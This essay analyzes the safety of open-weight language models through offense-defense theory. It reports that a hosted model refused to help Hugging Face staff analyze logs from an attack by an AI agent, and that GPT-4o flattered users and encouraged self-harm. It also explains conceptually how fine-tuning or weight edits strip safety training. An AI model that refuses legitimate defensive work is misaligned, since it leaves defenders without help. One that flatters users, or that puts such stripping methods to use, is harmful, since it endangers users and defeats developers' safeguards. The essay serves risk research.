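# Offense-defense theory and the safety of open-weight language models: does it predict whether fine-tuning attacks outpace realignment?

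## Open-weight models and how their safety training is removed or restored

A large language model is a computer program that turns one piece of text into another through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. Training adjusts each weight a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and the finished weights contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can therefore run the model and change it.

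The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets other people send requests through an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some people who download an open-weight model remove that training. Other people try to restore it or make it harder to remove.

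The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence on AI risk, lists seven levels of access to models, from those that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include the training data and all the code. Most published models fall in between. People often call them "open source", but their developers hold back the data and the training code. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that this can obscure how a model was developed. The missing data and code hardly matter for removing safety training, because the weights alone are enough.

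Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports hacking tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

### Safety training

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns most of what it knows, including dangerous information. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), today's leading models have a trillion or more weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The second stage uses far less data and shapes how the model behaves.

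Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, happens mostly in the second stage. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers add adversarial training, in which they write prompts designed to trick the model (jailbreaks) and train it to refuse those too. Both methods work, though imperfectly, and neither does much to change what the model knows. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so a model that refuses to explain something dangerous may well still contain the explanation.

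Closed models also have protections outside their weights. Their developers filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, and close abusers' accounts. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, and it will help honest users avoid accidents. But anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter out, and then the only protection left is what training put into the weights.

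### Fine-tuning, and why it costs so little

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Most of it is harmless and useful. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a community might adapt one to a language that large companies neglect.

Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model because the model has much less to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and nearly everything that money buys is already in the weights when fine-tuning begins. Still, full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, takes a lot of memory for a large model, because the computer has to store each weight, the latest estimate of how it should change, and some running averages of past changes. Full fine-tuning therefore usually takes about ten times as many chips as running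 the same model, according to Thinking Machines.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. A model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning replaces it with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W itself. LoRA requires the change to be the product of two thin matrices:

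W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

The saving is large for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Hu and colleagues give its width as 12,288, and a square matrix that wide has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, A and B together have 98,304, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues applied the method to only some of the model's matrices, so the saving over the whole model was larger, and the file they had to store for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W, which leaves an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original.

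The reduction in arithmetic is smaller. For a square matrix of width N, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out how each weight should change, or 3N² in all. LoRA keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with work on the thin matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr multiplications. When r is small, that is slightly more than two thirds of the number for full fine-tuning.

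Thinking Machines found that the add-on learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and falls behind only when the data exceed what it can store.

LoRA still requires loading the whole original model into memory, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out. Someone who can't afford the hardware to run a very large model therefore can't fine-tune it on their own machines either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude from this that the misuse risk from the very largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. (Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which publishes such models and so has a stake in the matter.) But they add that one capable team can do the work and share the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

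Attackers and defenders also have equal access to LoRA, which reduces the resources needed both to remove safety training and to restore it. If one task takes far more resources than the other, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the number of examples each needs or the number of model copies each has to reach.

### Fine-tuning attacks

A fine-tuning attack trains a published model further on a small set of examples to remove its safety training. If the attack succeeds, the result is a stripped model, a copy that no longer refuses requests and so doesn't need to be tricked into answering. A jailbreak instead tricks a model through the wording of a request. It leaves the weights unchanged and also works on closed models. Some people make a stripped model without further training, by calculating a change to the weights that stops the model from producing refusals.

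An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples were enough to undo even training techniques meant to resist this kind of tampering. The number of examples alone doesn't establish what an attack costs, because it leaves out the hardware and skill required.

Safety training can also weaken with no attacker involved. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets weakened a model's refusals. So a company that adapts a model for customer service may unknowingly make it less safe. Unlike an attacker, that company would probably want the model's safety training restored.

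Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defense can at most make the work "sufficiently onerous". If they are right, it makes more sense to ask how much work it takes to break a safeguard than whether it can be broken.

### Three kinds of repair

People use the word "repair" for three quite different jobs.

| Repair | Who can do it | When | Which copies it changes |
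|---|---|---|---|
| Realigning an altered copy | Whoever holds that copy | After the safety training is gone | That copy, and any copies made from it later |
| Publishing a corrected version | Usually the developer | Any time after the first release | Those of users who choose to switch |
| Hardening the model | The developer | Before release | Every copy of that release |

Realignment is further training that restores safe behavior to a model that has lost it. The customer-service company could do this, and so could a researcher who wants to know how hard it is, because both have the altered weights and want the repair to succeed. Nobody can do it to a copy on a stranger's computer. If an experiment showed that realignment is quick and cheap, that would be good news for the company, but the finding would not apply to a model whose owner wants to keep it without safety training.

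A corrected version reaches more people, but only those who choose to adopt it. When the developer of a closed model fixes a fault, every user gets the fix at once because the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model can upload better weights and recommend them, but the old weights still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

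Hardening means making changes before release so that safety training, or the absence of dangerous knowledge, survives later tampering. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker has less to uncover, or use training methods intended to make refusals harder to remove. Hardening is the only one of the three repairs that affects an attacker's copy without the attacker's consent. But the developer gets only one attempt per release, and attackers can then study the published model for as long as they like and choose a method that suits it.

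### What publication gives up, and what it buys

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of controlling the model. It can no longer see what people use the model for, make them keep its filters, ban those who abuse the model, force them to update, or take it back.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete models, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy someone else saved.

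Closed models can be tampered with too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which customers can use to override safeguards. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the developer of a closed model can patch the fault or cut off the customer.

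A developer can delay losing control of a model by publishing its weights last. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, first having vetted security partners test the model, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to find faults while it can still fix them for every user. Once the weights are published, the developer has no more control than if it had released them immediately.

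Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, the clearest of which is privacy. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the site's staff tried to analyze the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, but it refused on safety grounds, so a measure meant to prevent harm hindered the defenders. They used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and sent none of the logs or stolen credentials to an outside company.

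Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. A long run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic. At advertised prices, the same run would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

Open weights also help independent researchers, who need them for some work on how models function internally and for tampering tests that show how well safety training holds up. Much of what people outside the companies know about fine-tuning attacks comes from researchers who could download a model and try one. AISI also counts it as a benefit that users can build on an open-weight model knowing that its provider can't change or discontinue it. For the same reason, the developer can't recall the model from people who misuse it.

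### Two parties with different costs

Attackers and defenders work under different conditions. An attacker needs to succeed only once, on their own copy and at a time of their choosing, and can then give the result to anyone. A defender must either work before release, without knowing which attacks will come, or work afterwards on copies whose holders have to cooperate. Researchers can measure the resources that attacks and realignment each require, and these different conditions alone don't show that attacks require less.

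The political scientist Robert Jervis set out offense-defense theory in 1978 to explain conflict between states. He started from a comparison of this kind, asking whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell the means of attack from the means of defense. Does the theory correctly predict who gets ahead when one party pays to strip the safety training from published models and the other pays to restore or protect it?

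## What offense-defense theory says

States that want only to keep what they have still arm against one another, and sometimes go to war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this can happen. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or rescue them, so each has to provide for its own safety. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

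Britain's navy is one of his examples. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. But the Germans knew that in any quarrel the British could hold German trade and colonies hostage.

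Fear alone can wreck cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to leave first. A hunter who will starve without a meal today needs very little suspicion to do so. Similarly, a state that a rival could easily destroy needs little suspicion to stop cooperating, while a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

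### The two variables

Jervis argued that whether one state's gain in security is another's loss depends on the balance between offense and defense, and on how easy it is to tell the two apart (their distinguishability).

He defines offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This covers two separate questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or wait to be attacked.

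The cost of offsetting an attacker's forces matters most for arms races. If a state can offset a dollar of attacking forces for less than a dollar, it can answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival can answer with one that is smaller still, and spending levels off. If offsetting a dollar costs more than a dollar, each answer has to be larger than the last. In a crisis, what matters most is whether striking first gives an advantage. When it wins wars, a government that expects war has a reason to start it, even if it would much rather have peace, and it knows that its rival has the same reason. When waiting is safe, both can prepare to defend themselves without alarming each other.

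Geography and technology do most to determine who has the advantage. Oceans, mountains and wide rivers help defenders, who can gather behind them while attackers cross a few at a time. Technology has helped each side at different times, and even experts find its effect hard to judge. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts thought that new antitank missiles had restored the advantage to defenders. A missile cost $20,000 and a tank $500,000, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank, but the prices didn't show how many of each weapon the two sides would need to win. Further study of the war cast doubt on the analysts' view, and Jervis thought no firm judgment was possible.

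Distinguishability can relieve the security dilemma more than a defensive advantage does. If a state can buy forces that protect it but can't attack anyone, it can make itself safer without making others less safe. Peaceful states can then recognize one another by what they buy. They also get some warning when another state starts buying offensive forces, and they can agree to ban such forces.

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis was less pessimistic. He argued that the essence of defense is keeping the other side out, so anything that can't move into enemy territory is mostly defensive. Examples include forts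 and Russia's railroads, which were built to a wider gauge than its neighbors'. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without antiaircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon, to cover its troops.

Peaceful states also sometimes want offensive forces, because defense is too expensive or because they need to retake lost territory or keep a promise to an ally. So a state that buys such forces doesn't necessarily have bad intentions.

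### Four situations and what follows from them

The two variables combine into four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell attacking forces from defending ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, because attacking is the best protection. | The dilemma remains but is milder. Peaceful states can often all be reasonably safe. |
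| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states arm differently from aggressors and get warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking forces. |

Jervis thought that in most periods of history, defense had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces were hard to tell apart. Fortifications made attacks difficult, but the armies behind them could also march out to attack. Nobody can block a nuclear attack, but attacking a country that can still retaliate afterward is pointless, so he treated the ability to retaliate as equivalent to a strong defense.

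When offense has the advantage, the theory predicts arms races, pressure to strike first, and frequent, short, decisive wars. It also predicts that states will recruit allies in peacetime, because they won't have time once fighting starts. When defense has the advantage, states can react slowly to one another, and the wars that do occur tend to become long, very expensive stalemates.

Europe before 1914 fits the more dangerous set of predictions. Bismarck's quick victories in the previous century had persuaded leaders that offense had the advantage, so they spent heavily on arms, sought lasting alliances, and raced to mobilize once war seemed likely. But when war came, trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender. Jervis argues that the prewar years would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood the weapons they already owned.

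*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) expanded the theory by listing ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely. Several restate Jervis's points about fear, greed and arms races. Van Evera adds that when conquest is easy, states negotiate less because they gain more by cheating on agreements. They also keep more secrets, which leads them to misjudge one another. Offensive advantage reinforces itself too, because states buy more of whichever kind of force works.

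He gives an example of why surprise becomes more tempting. Suppose a first strike reverses the ratio of forces, so that a state outnumbered two to one now outnumbers its rival two to one. That reversal changes little if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, but it can decide the war if the attacker needs only one and a half times as many.

Van Evera uses "offense dominant" to mean that conquest is easier than usual, though he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense. He distinguishes the real balance from the one leaders believe in. In his three case studies of modern Europe, ancient China and the United States, leaders' beliefs had a larger effect than the real balance.

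### Turning the balance into a number

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, turned the dollar-for-dollar question into a definition. If a defender has spent X on its forces, and an attacker would have to spend Y on the forces needed to take the defender's territory, then:

offense-defense balance = Y / X

A higher ratio favors defense. The ratio doesn't determine who would win, however, because the attacker may be much richer than the defender. To judge the attacker's chances, Glaser and Kaufmann divide its relative resources by the balance:

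attacker's prospects = (attacker's resources / defender's resources) / (Y / X)

Suppose a defender spends 100 and an attacker would need to spend 300. The balance is then 3. If the attacker has twice the defender's resources, its prospects are 2/3. If it commits the same share of its resources as the defender does, it can spend 200, which is 100 less than it needs, so it will probably fail.

An attacker with four times the defender's resources could spend 400 and would probably win, even though the balance still favors defense by three to one. A new weapon could also change the result. If it cut the attacker's requirement from 300 to 150, the balance would fall to 1.5, and the attacker with only twice the defender's resources would have prospects of 1.33. The prospects figure shows whether an attacker can afford the forces it needs, and by how much, but it isn't a probability.

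Two people could still measure the same border and get different ratios, so Glaser and Kaufmann add six specifications.

The offense-defense balance depends on what each side loses in fighting as well as what it spends preparing to fight. An attacker willing to accept heavy losses can often win with a smaller force than one trying to keep its soldiers alive. Comparing only what the two sides spent on their armies would leave out those losses and make the first attacker's victory look cheap.

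An analyst has to specify the attacker's goal before measuring the balance. Seizing a border province takes fewer resources than conquering a whole country, so the balance between the same two states can be low for one goal and high for the other.

Offense-defense theory concerns the final outcome of a war rather than the outcomes of single battles. A defender may retreat on purpose, let the attacker outrun its supplies, and then win back everything it gave up. Counting battles would wrongly suggest that the attacker had the advantage.

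The theory assumes that both sides make the best use of what they have. Germany broke through the Ardennes with tanks in 1940, but Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's judgment that France could have cut off the attack if it had kept its own armor together in reserve. The French defeat may therefore reflect bad planning rather than a balance that favored offense.

The offense-defense balance is a property of a pair of states, not of the whole international system. Two neighbors on an open plain can have a very different balance from two countries separated by an ocean, even if all four have the same weapons.

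Each pair of countries has two balances, one for each direction of attack. A country that lies behind mountains and keeps its industry far inland may be very hard to conquer, while a neighbor with factories along the border may be fairly easy to conquer.

The offense-defense balance is hard to measure because wars rarely repeat under controlled conditions. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, suggested an experiment to measure a simpler version of the balance that depends only on technology. At a US Army training center, the commander of a defending force would get a fixed budget to spend on troops and equipment of their choice. The attacking commander would get a larger budget in each exercise until the attackers won a set share of the time, perhaps 70 or 90 percent. The budget they needed would be the measure of the balance. The threshold is arbitrary, but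 repeating the experiment each year with the same threshold would show whether attack was becoming cheaper.

### When a balance is stable, and what shifts it

The ratio can quantify Jervis's reasoning about arms races. Suppose two states have a balance of 3 in each direction, and their forces can both attack and defend. If one adds 30 to its spending, its rival needs 10 more to be as safe as before, the first state then needs about 3.3 more to offset those 10, and so on. The total increase approaches 45. With a balance of 0.5 in each direction, the rival would need 60 more to offset the same 30, the first state would then need 120, the rival 240, and the total would grow without limit.

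In general, the responses shrink if the product of the two balances is greater than 1. One state's exposed border therefore doesn't have to cause an arms race if the other state is hard enough to attack. If the first state's new forces can only defend, its rival has nothing to offset, so the sequence never begins.

The ratio can change. A new technology may reduce what the attacker needs, as cannon did for armies that once had to starve out a castle or storm its walls. Lower prices can have the same effect. Lynn-Jones notes that if tanks help attackers, cheaper tanks help them more. Geography changes less often, but a state that expands or retreats to a mountain range becomes easier to defend.

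The size of the forces matters too, since the ratio can change with the level of spending. According to Van Evera, mass armies helped attackers for a time because they could march past border forts without leaving most of their soldiers behind to besiege them. But in the First World War, the armies on the western front were large enough to cover the whole frontier, so attackers could no longer go around them and size began to favor the defender.

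An attacker may also be able to use captured resources for further conquest. If taking a country requires 300 in resources and the first provinces captured provide 60 in usable resources, the attacker has to supply only 240 itself, and the balance drops from 3 to 2.4. How much a conqueror can use depends partly on whether the population resists, which is one reason nationalism tends to help defenders.

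### Disputes over the concept

Scholars still define the offense-defense balance in different ways, a problem the political scientist Jack Levy raised in 1984. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) list definitions based on how easy it is to conquer territory, the characteristics of weapons, the relative resources an attacker needs, and the ratio of costs. A finding that holds under one definition may not hold under another. For example, a weapon that moves quickly might count as offensive by its characteristics but be more useful to defenders rushing to close a gap.

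Glaser and Kaufmann's specifications were a response to this complaint, and they drew new objections. In *Correspondence* (1998), an exchange of letters by Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, several critics challenged both their article and Van Evera's. One objection, as Lynn-Jones summarizes it, was that their balance gets mixed up with power and skill. Their definition separates these by accounting for resources separately and assuming that both sides fight as well as they can. But no one has observed a war in which both sides did, so researchers have to estimate how such a war would have gone, and their estimates may differ.

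Van Evera's version has a more serious problem because he counts alliances, popular support for governments and the behavior of neutral countries as part of the balance, along with technology and geography. Richard Betts called the result a "gross megavariable" and argued that it made the theory nearly circular. If the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy or hard, it's not very surprising that aggressors do better when the balance favors them. Van Evera responded by inviting critics to find mistakes in his historical judgments. That would test whether he had applied his definition correctly, but not whether the definition was too broad.

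Lynn-Jones defended the theory against its critics in a 1995 article. By 2001 he thought scholars should stop looking for a single correct balance and admit that they had several theories, each with its own definition and predictions.

Another critic, Jonathan Shimshoni, argued that states try to change the balance rather than accept it. A clever army looks for ways to create an advantage, and may find one that nobody expected. The assumption that both sides make the best use of their forces covers only the good ideas already available to them. Van Evera agrees that people can change the balance, and gives the example of blitzkrieg, a doctrine that made the tank an effective means of attack. Shimshoni's point means that a ratio measured today could be a poor guide to next year's war, though it doesn't make the ratio useless.

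### Disputes over the evidence

In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) tested the part of the theory that concerns technology, using railroads, improvements in artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. The usual view is that technologies that help armies move favor offense, while those that increase firepower favor defense. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of this have little effect on the likelihood of war. This contradicts Van Evera, who found that perceptions have an even larger effect than the real balance.

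Nuclear weapons should be the theory's best case, because most of its supporters think these weapons gave defenders an enormous advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union did avoid fighting each other directly. But they also ran a vigorous arms race, which should have been unnecessary if both were so safe, and smaller wars remained common. Lynn-Jones calls the evidence mixed at best. He suggests that the technological balance may matter only when it is extreme, and that this version of the theory may have reached a dead end. Supporters can add geography, alliances and other factors to improve the fit, but each addition strengthens Betts's objection.

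James Fearon questioned the theory's central prediction that offensive advantage causes war. His 1995 conference paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found the European record "decidedly mixed". He also pointed out that easy conquest could make states more cautious, because losing a war would be more likely to destroy them. Van Evera concedes that this seems logical, but replies that hardly any policymakers in the historical record reasoned that way. His reply is a fair answer to the argument about caution, but it doesn't explain the mixed record since 1648.

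Van Evera and Fearon studied much of the same history, but their disagreement is hard to resolve because Van Evera's scores for the balance in each period are his own estimates. At a 2000 conference on the theory, Dan Reiter argued that its lack of empirical support was reason enough to abandon it. A less drastic conclusion is that nobody can test the theory properly without a way to measure the balance that doesn't depend on knowing which wars followed.

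Bressler and colleagues accept that offensive advantage makes war more likely, but deny that it always leaves states worse off. In the simplest version of their model, two identical states have resources of 1 in each period and spend a share *a* of them on arms. They also split a disputed prize worth *v*. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and territory worth *g*, bears a cost *c*, and never has to buy arms again. The loser gets nothing. Both value next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's. These payoffs imply that attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile when the chance of victory exceeds:

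p* = [v/2 + δ(1 − a)] / [v − c + δ(1 + g)]

The top of the fraction is what a state gives up by ending the peace, and the bottom is what it gains by winning. With v = 0.4, c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a state that spends a fifth of its resources on arms should attack if its chance of winning is above 59 percent. If it spends half, the threshold falls to 42 percent, because the arms that deter an attack also make peace less valuable to the state paying for them.

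This produces a U-shaped relationship between how easy it is to attack and how well off states are. States are best off when defense is so strong that they can keep the peace with little spending on deterrence. As attacking gets easier, they have to spend more, and if war comes anyway, it is long and destructive. When attacking becomes easier still, war is likely but quick, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. In Japan, for example, warlords fought for more than a century before new technology and military organization allowed one of them to control the whole country, which then had more than two centuries of peace.

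Bressler and colleagues warn against reading this as a case for offense. Leaders have often overestimated how easily they could win, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980 and ended up in a war of attrition that lasted years. But if the model is right, making attacks somewhat harder does not always help, because it could leave both sides paying for an arms race and then fighting a longer war.

### What would count as a successful prediction

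Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the puzzle behind Jervis's theory as how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. The explanation applies to parties that can each threaten the other, can't be sure of the other's intentions, and have nobody to protect them. It doesn't fit a homeowner and a burglar. There is no security dilemma between them because, as Jervis observed, people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals. The cost ratio could still be useful in that case, since someone could measure how much a burglar has to spend to get past a hundred-dollar lock.

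Anyone who applies the theory to another field, such as cyberattacks or AI, could therefore be making either of two predictions. One is about outcomes. An attacker should succeed if the ratio of its resources to the defender's is large enough to overcome the balance. To test this, a researcher would have to define success, measure the resources that attack and defense require without inferring them from the result, and then see who wins. The results should also change when the ratio does.

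The theory also predicts how parties that fear each other will behave. If offense gets easier, they should arm faster, strike earlier and keep more secrets. If they become able to recognize purely defensive measures, they should relax. Finding that people carry out more attacks when attacks are easier would not be enough to support this prediction, since anyone would expect that without the theory.

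## How the theory was carried over to cyberattacks and published AI research

Cyberattacks don't capture territory, and the forces on each side are mostly people who understand software. Scholars applying offense-defense theory to cyberattacks therefore had to decide what counts as success and which costs matter. Others later faced the same choices with AI research, where the people who publish a result often don't know who will use it. Their choices affect what the theory predicts about open-weight models.

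### Counting value and skill as well as cost

Most scholars and policymakers who wrote about cyberspace in the 2010s thought that it favored offense. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argued that nobody could sensibly make that claim about cyberspace as a whole. Her measure compares what each side has left after paying its costs:

attacker's side: value of the attack − cost of the attack

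defender's side: value of the defense − cost of the defense

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio leaves out the value of the target. An attack that costs ten times as much as the defense may still be worth making if the target is valuable enough to the attacker.

Slayton also treated skill as central. Suppose an attacker and a defender both search a program for randomly scattered flaws. The larger the program, the more flaws it has, and the less likely the defender is to find them all first. This seems to favor attackers, though a defender can respond by inspecting its whole system, checking for common errors before using it, and installing updates promptly. Her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017), attributes most of offense's apparent advantage to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

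Glaser and Kaufmann would exclude poor management, since they assume both sides do as well as they can. Slayton's balance instead describes two particular organizations and their goals, and it can change when one of them hires better staff.

Her main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used in 2010 to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In a reply to a reviewer, *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017), she estimates that it probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. The attackers' main expense was intelligence, because they had to learn how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person rather than write it down. The attack set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months.

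On cost alone, defense had an advantage of roughly ten to one in the Stuxnet case. But Iran seemed to value keeping its nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, and the attackers seemed to value stopping it at about the same amount. Suppose the attackers spent $300 million and Iran spent $30 million. Subtracting those costs from one year's value leaves $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for Iran, which are nearly the same. Slayton concludes that neither side was likely to care much about cost. She also calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective, but at $10 billion a year even a two-month delay would be worth about $1.7 billion, so the attack may have been worth what it cost.

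In the review *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was cheap to secure. Slayton replied that influential cases are worth studying even when they aren't typical. She agreed that her figures were rough and said she had done the calculation largely to show how uncertain any such estimate is.

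Valeriano thought wargames could provide better data. Slayton had already asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organizers didn't keep count, because recording each attempt would have distracted the participants. They also didn't think the exercise was realistic enough to be a good source of data.

Fine-tuning attacks are much easier to study. A researcher can download a model, attack it, then go back to the original file and try again with a larger budget, which is close to the experiment Lynn-Jones imagined for an army training center. Such an experiment measures how much an attack costs, but not how much it is worth to the attacker. Someone who wants a ruder chatbot and someone who wants help building a weapon might pay the same amount for the same attack, but they probably wouldn't give up at the same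 point if the price rose.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In an early version of the theory, Lynn-Jones described the balance as a fixed ratio. This implies that an attacker who needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million to defeat one who spends $2 million, which may not be true. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by measuring the balance at whatever level the defender has chosen to spend. The balance can then differ from one level to another, so Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how it changes as both sides invest more.

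They start with a function, F(A, D), that gives the success an attacker can expect from investing A against a defender who invests D. Success can be a matter of degree, such as the number of soldiers who get through a border. The function provides two measures of the offense-defense balance. One is how much the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success, and the other is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of the two investments.

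They argue that in many conflicts, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

One of their examples is a search for flaws in software. A program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with:

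usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Here A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and (N − D) / N is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. For a program with ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Effort the attacker needs for one usable flaw | Attacker's needed effort divided by defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
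| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough | No ratio exists |

The last column is the balance in Glaser and Kaufmann's form, where a higher number favors defense. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Eventually the defender has found nearly everything, and extra effort gains the attacker very little. A defender that raises its effort from 1 to 5 is worse off if the attacker does the same, but it would be safe if both raised their effort to 10.

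The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools, the defender does better than the table shows. If programmers add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender may never reach the bottom row.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, that changes in quantity are easier to forecast than new kinds of attack, which bring new tactics that people have to learn by trial and error. LoRA is partly a change in quantity, since it lets attackers and defenders do more fine-tuning with the same hardware. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why equal gains for both sides might not cancel out.

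The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- The defender can make any single point safe by protecting it fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

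A warship that defends itself with missiles probably fails the second condition. Its interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough to form a solid wall, so adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

Published models don't easily meet the first condition, because a developer can't protect the copies that attackers already have, however much it spends. Before release, the developer might be able to protect every copy, but the pattern would require a defense against every practical way of retraining the model. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, developers can't build such a defense.

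### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

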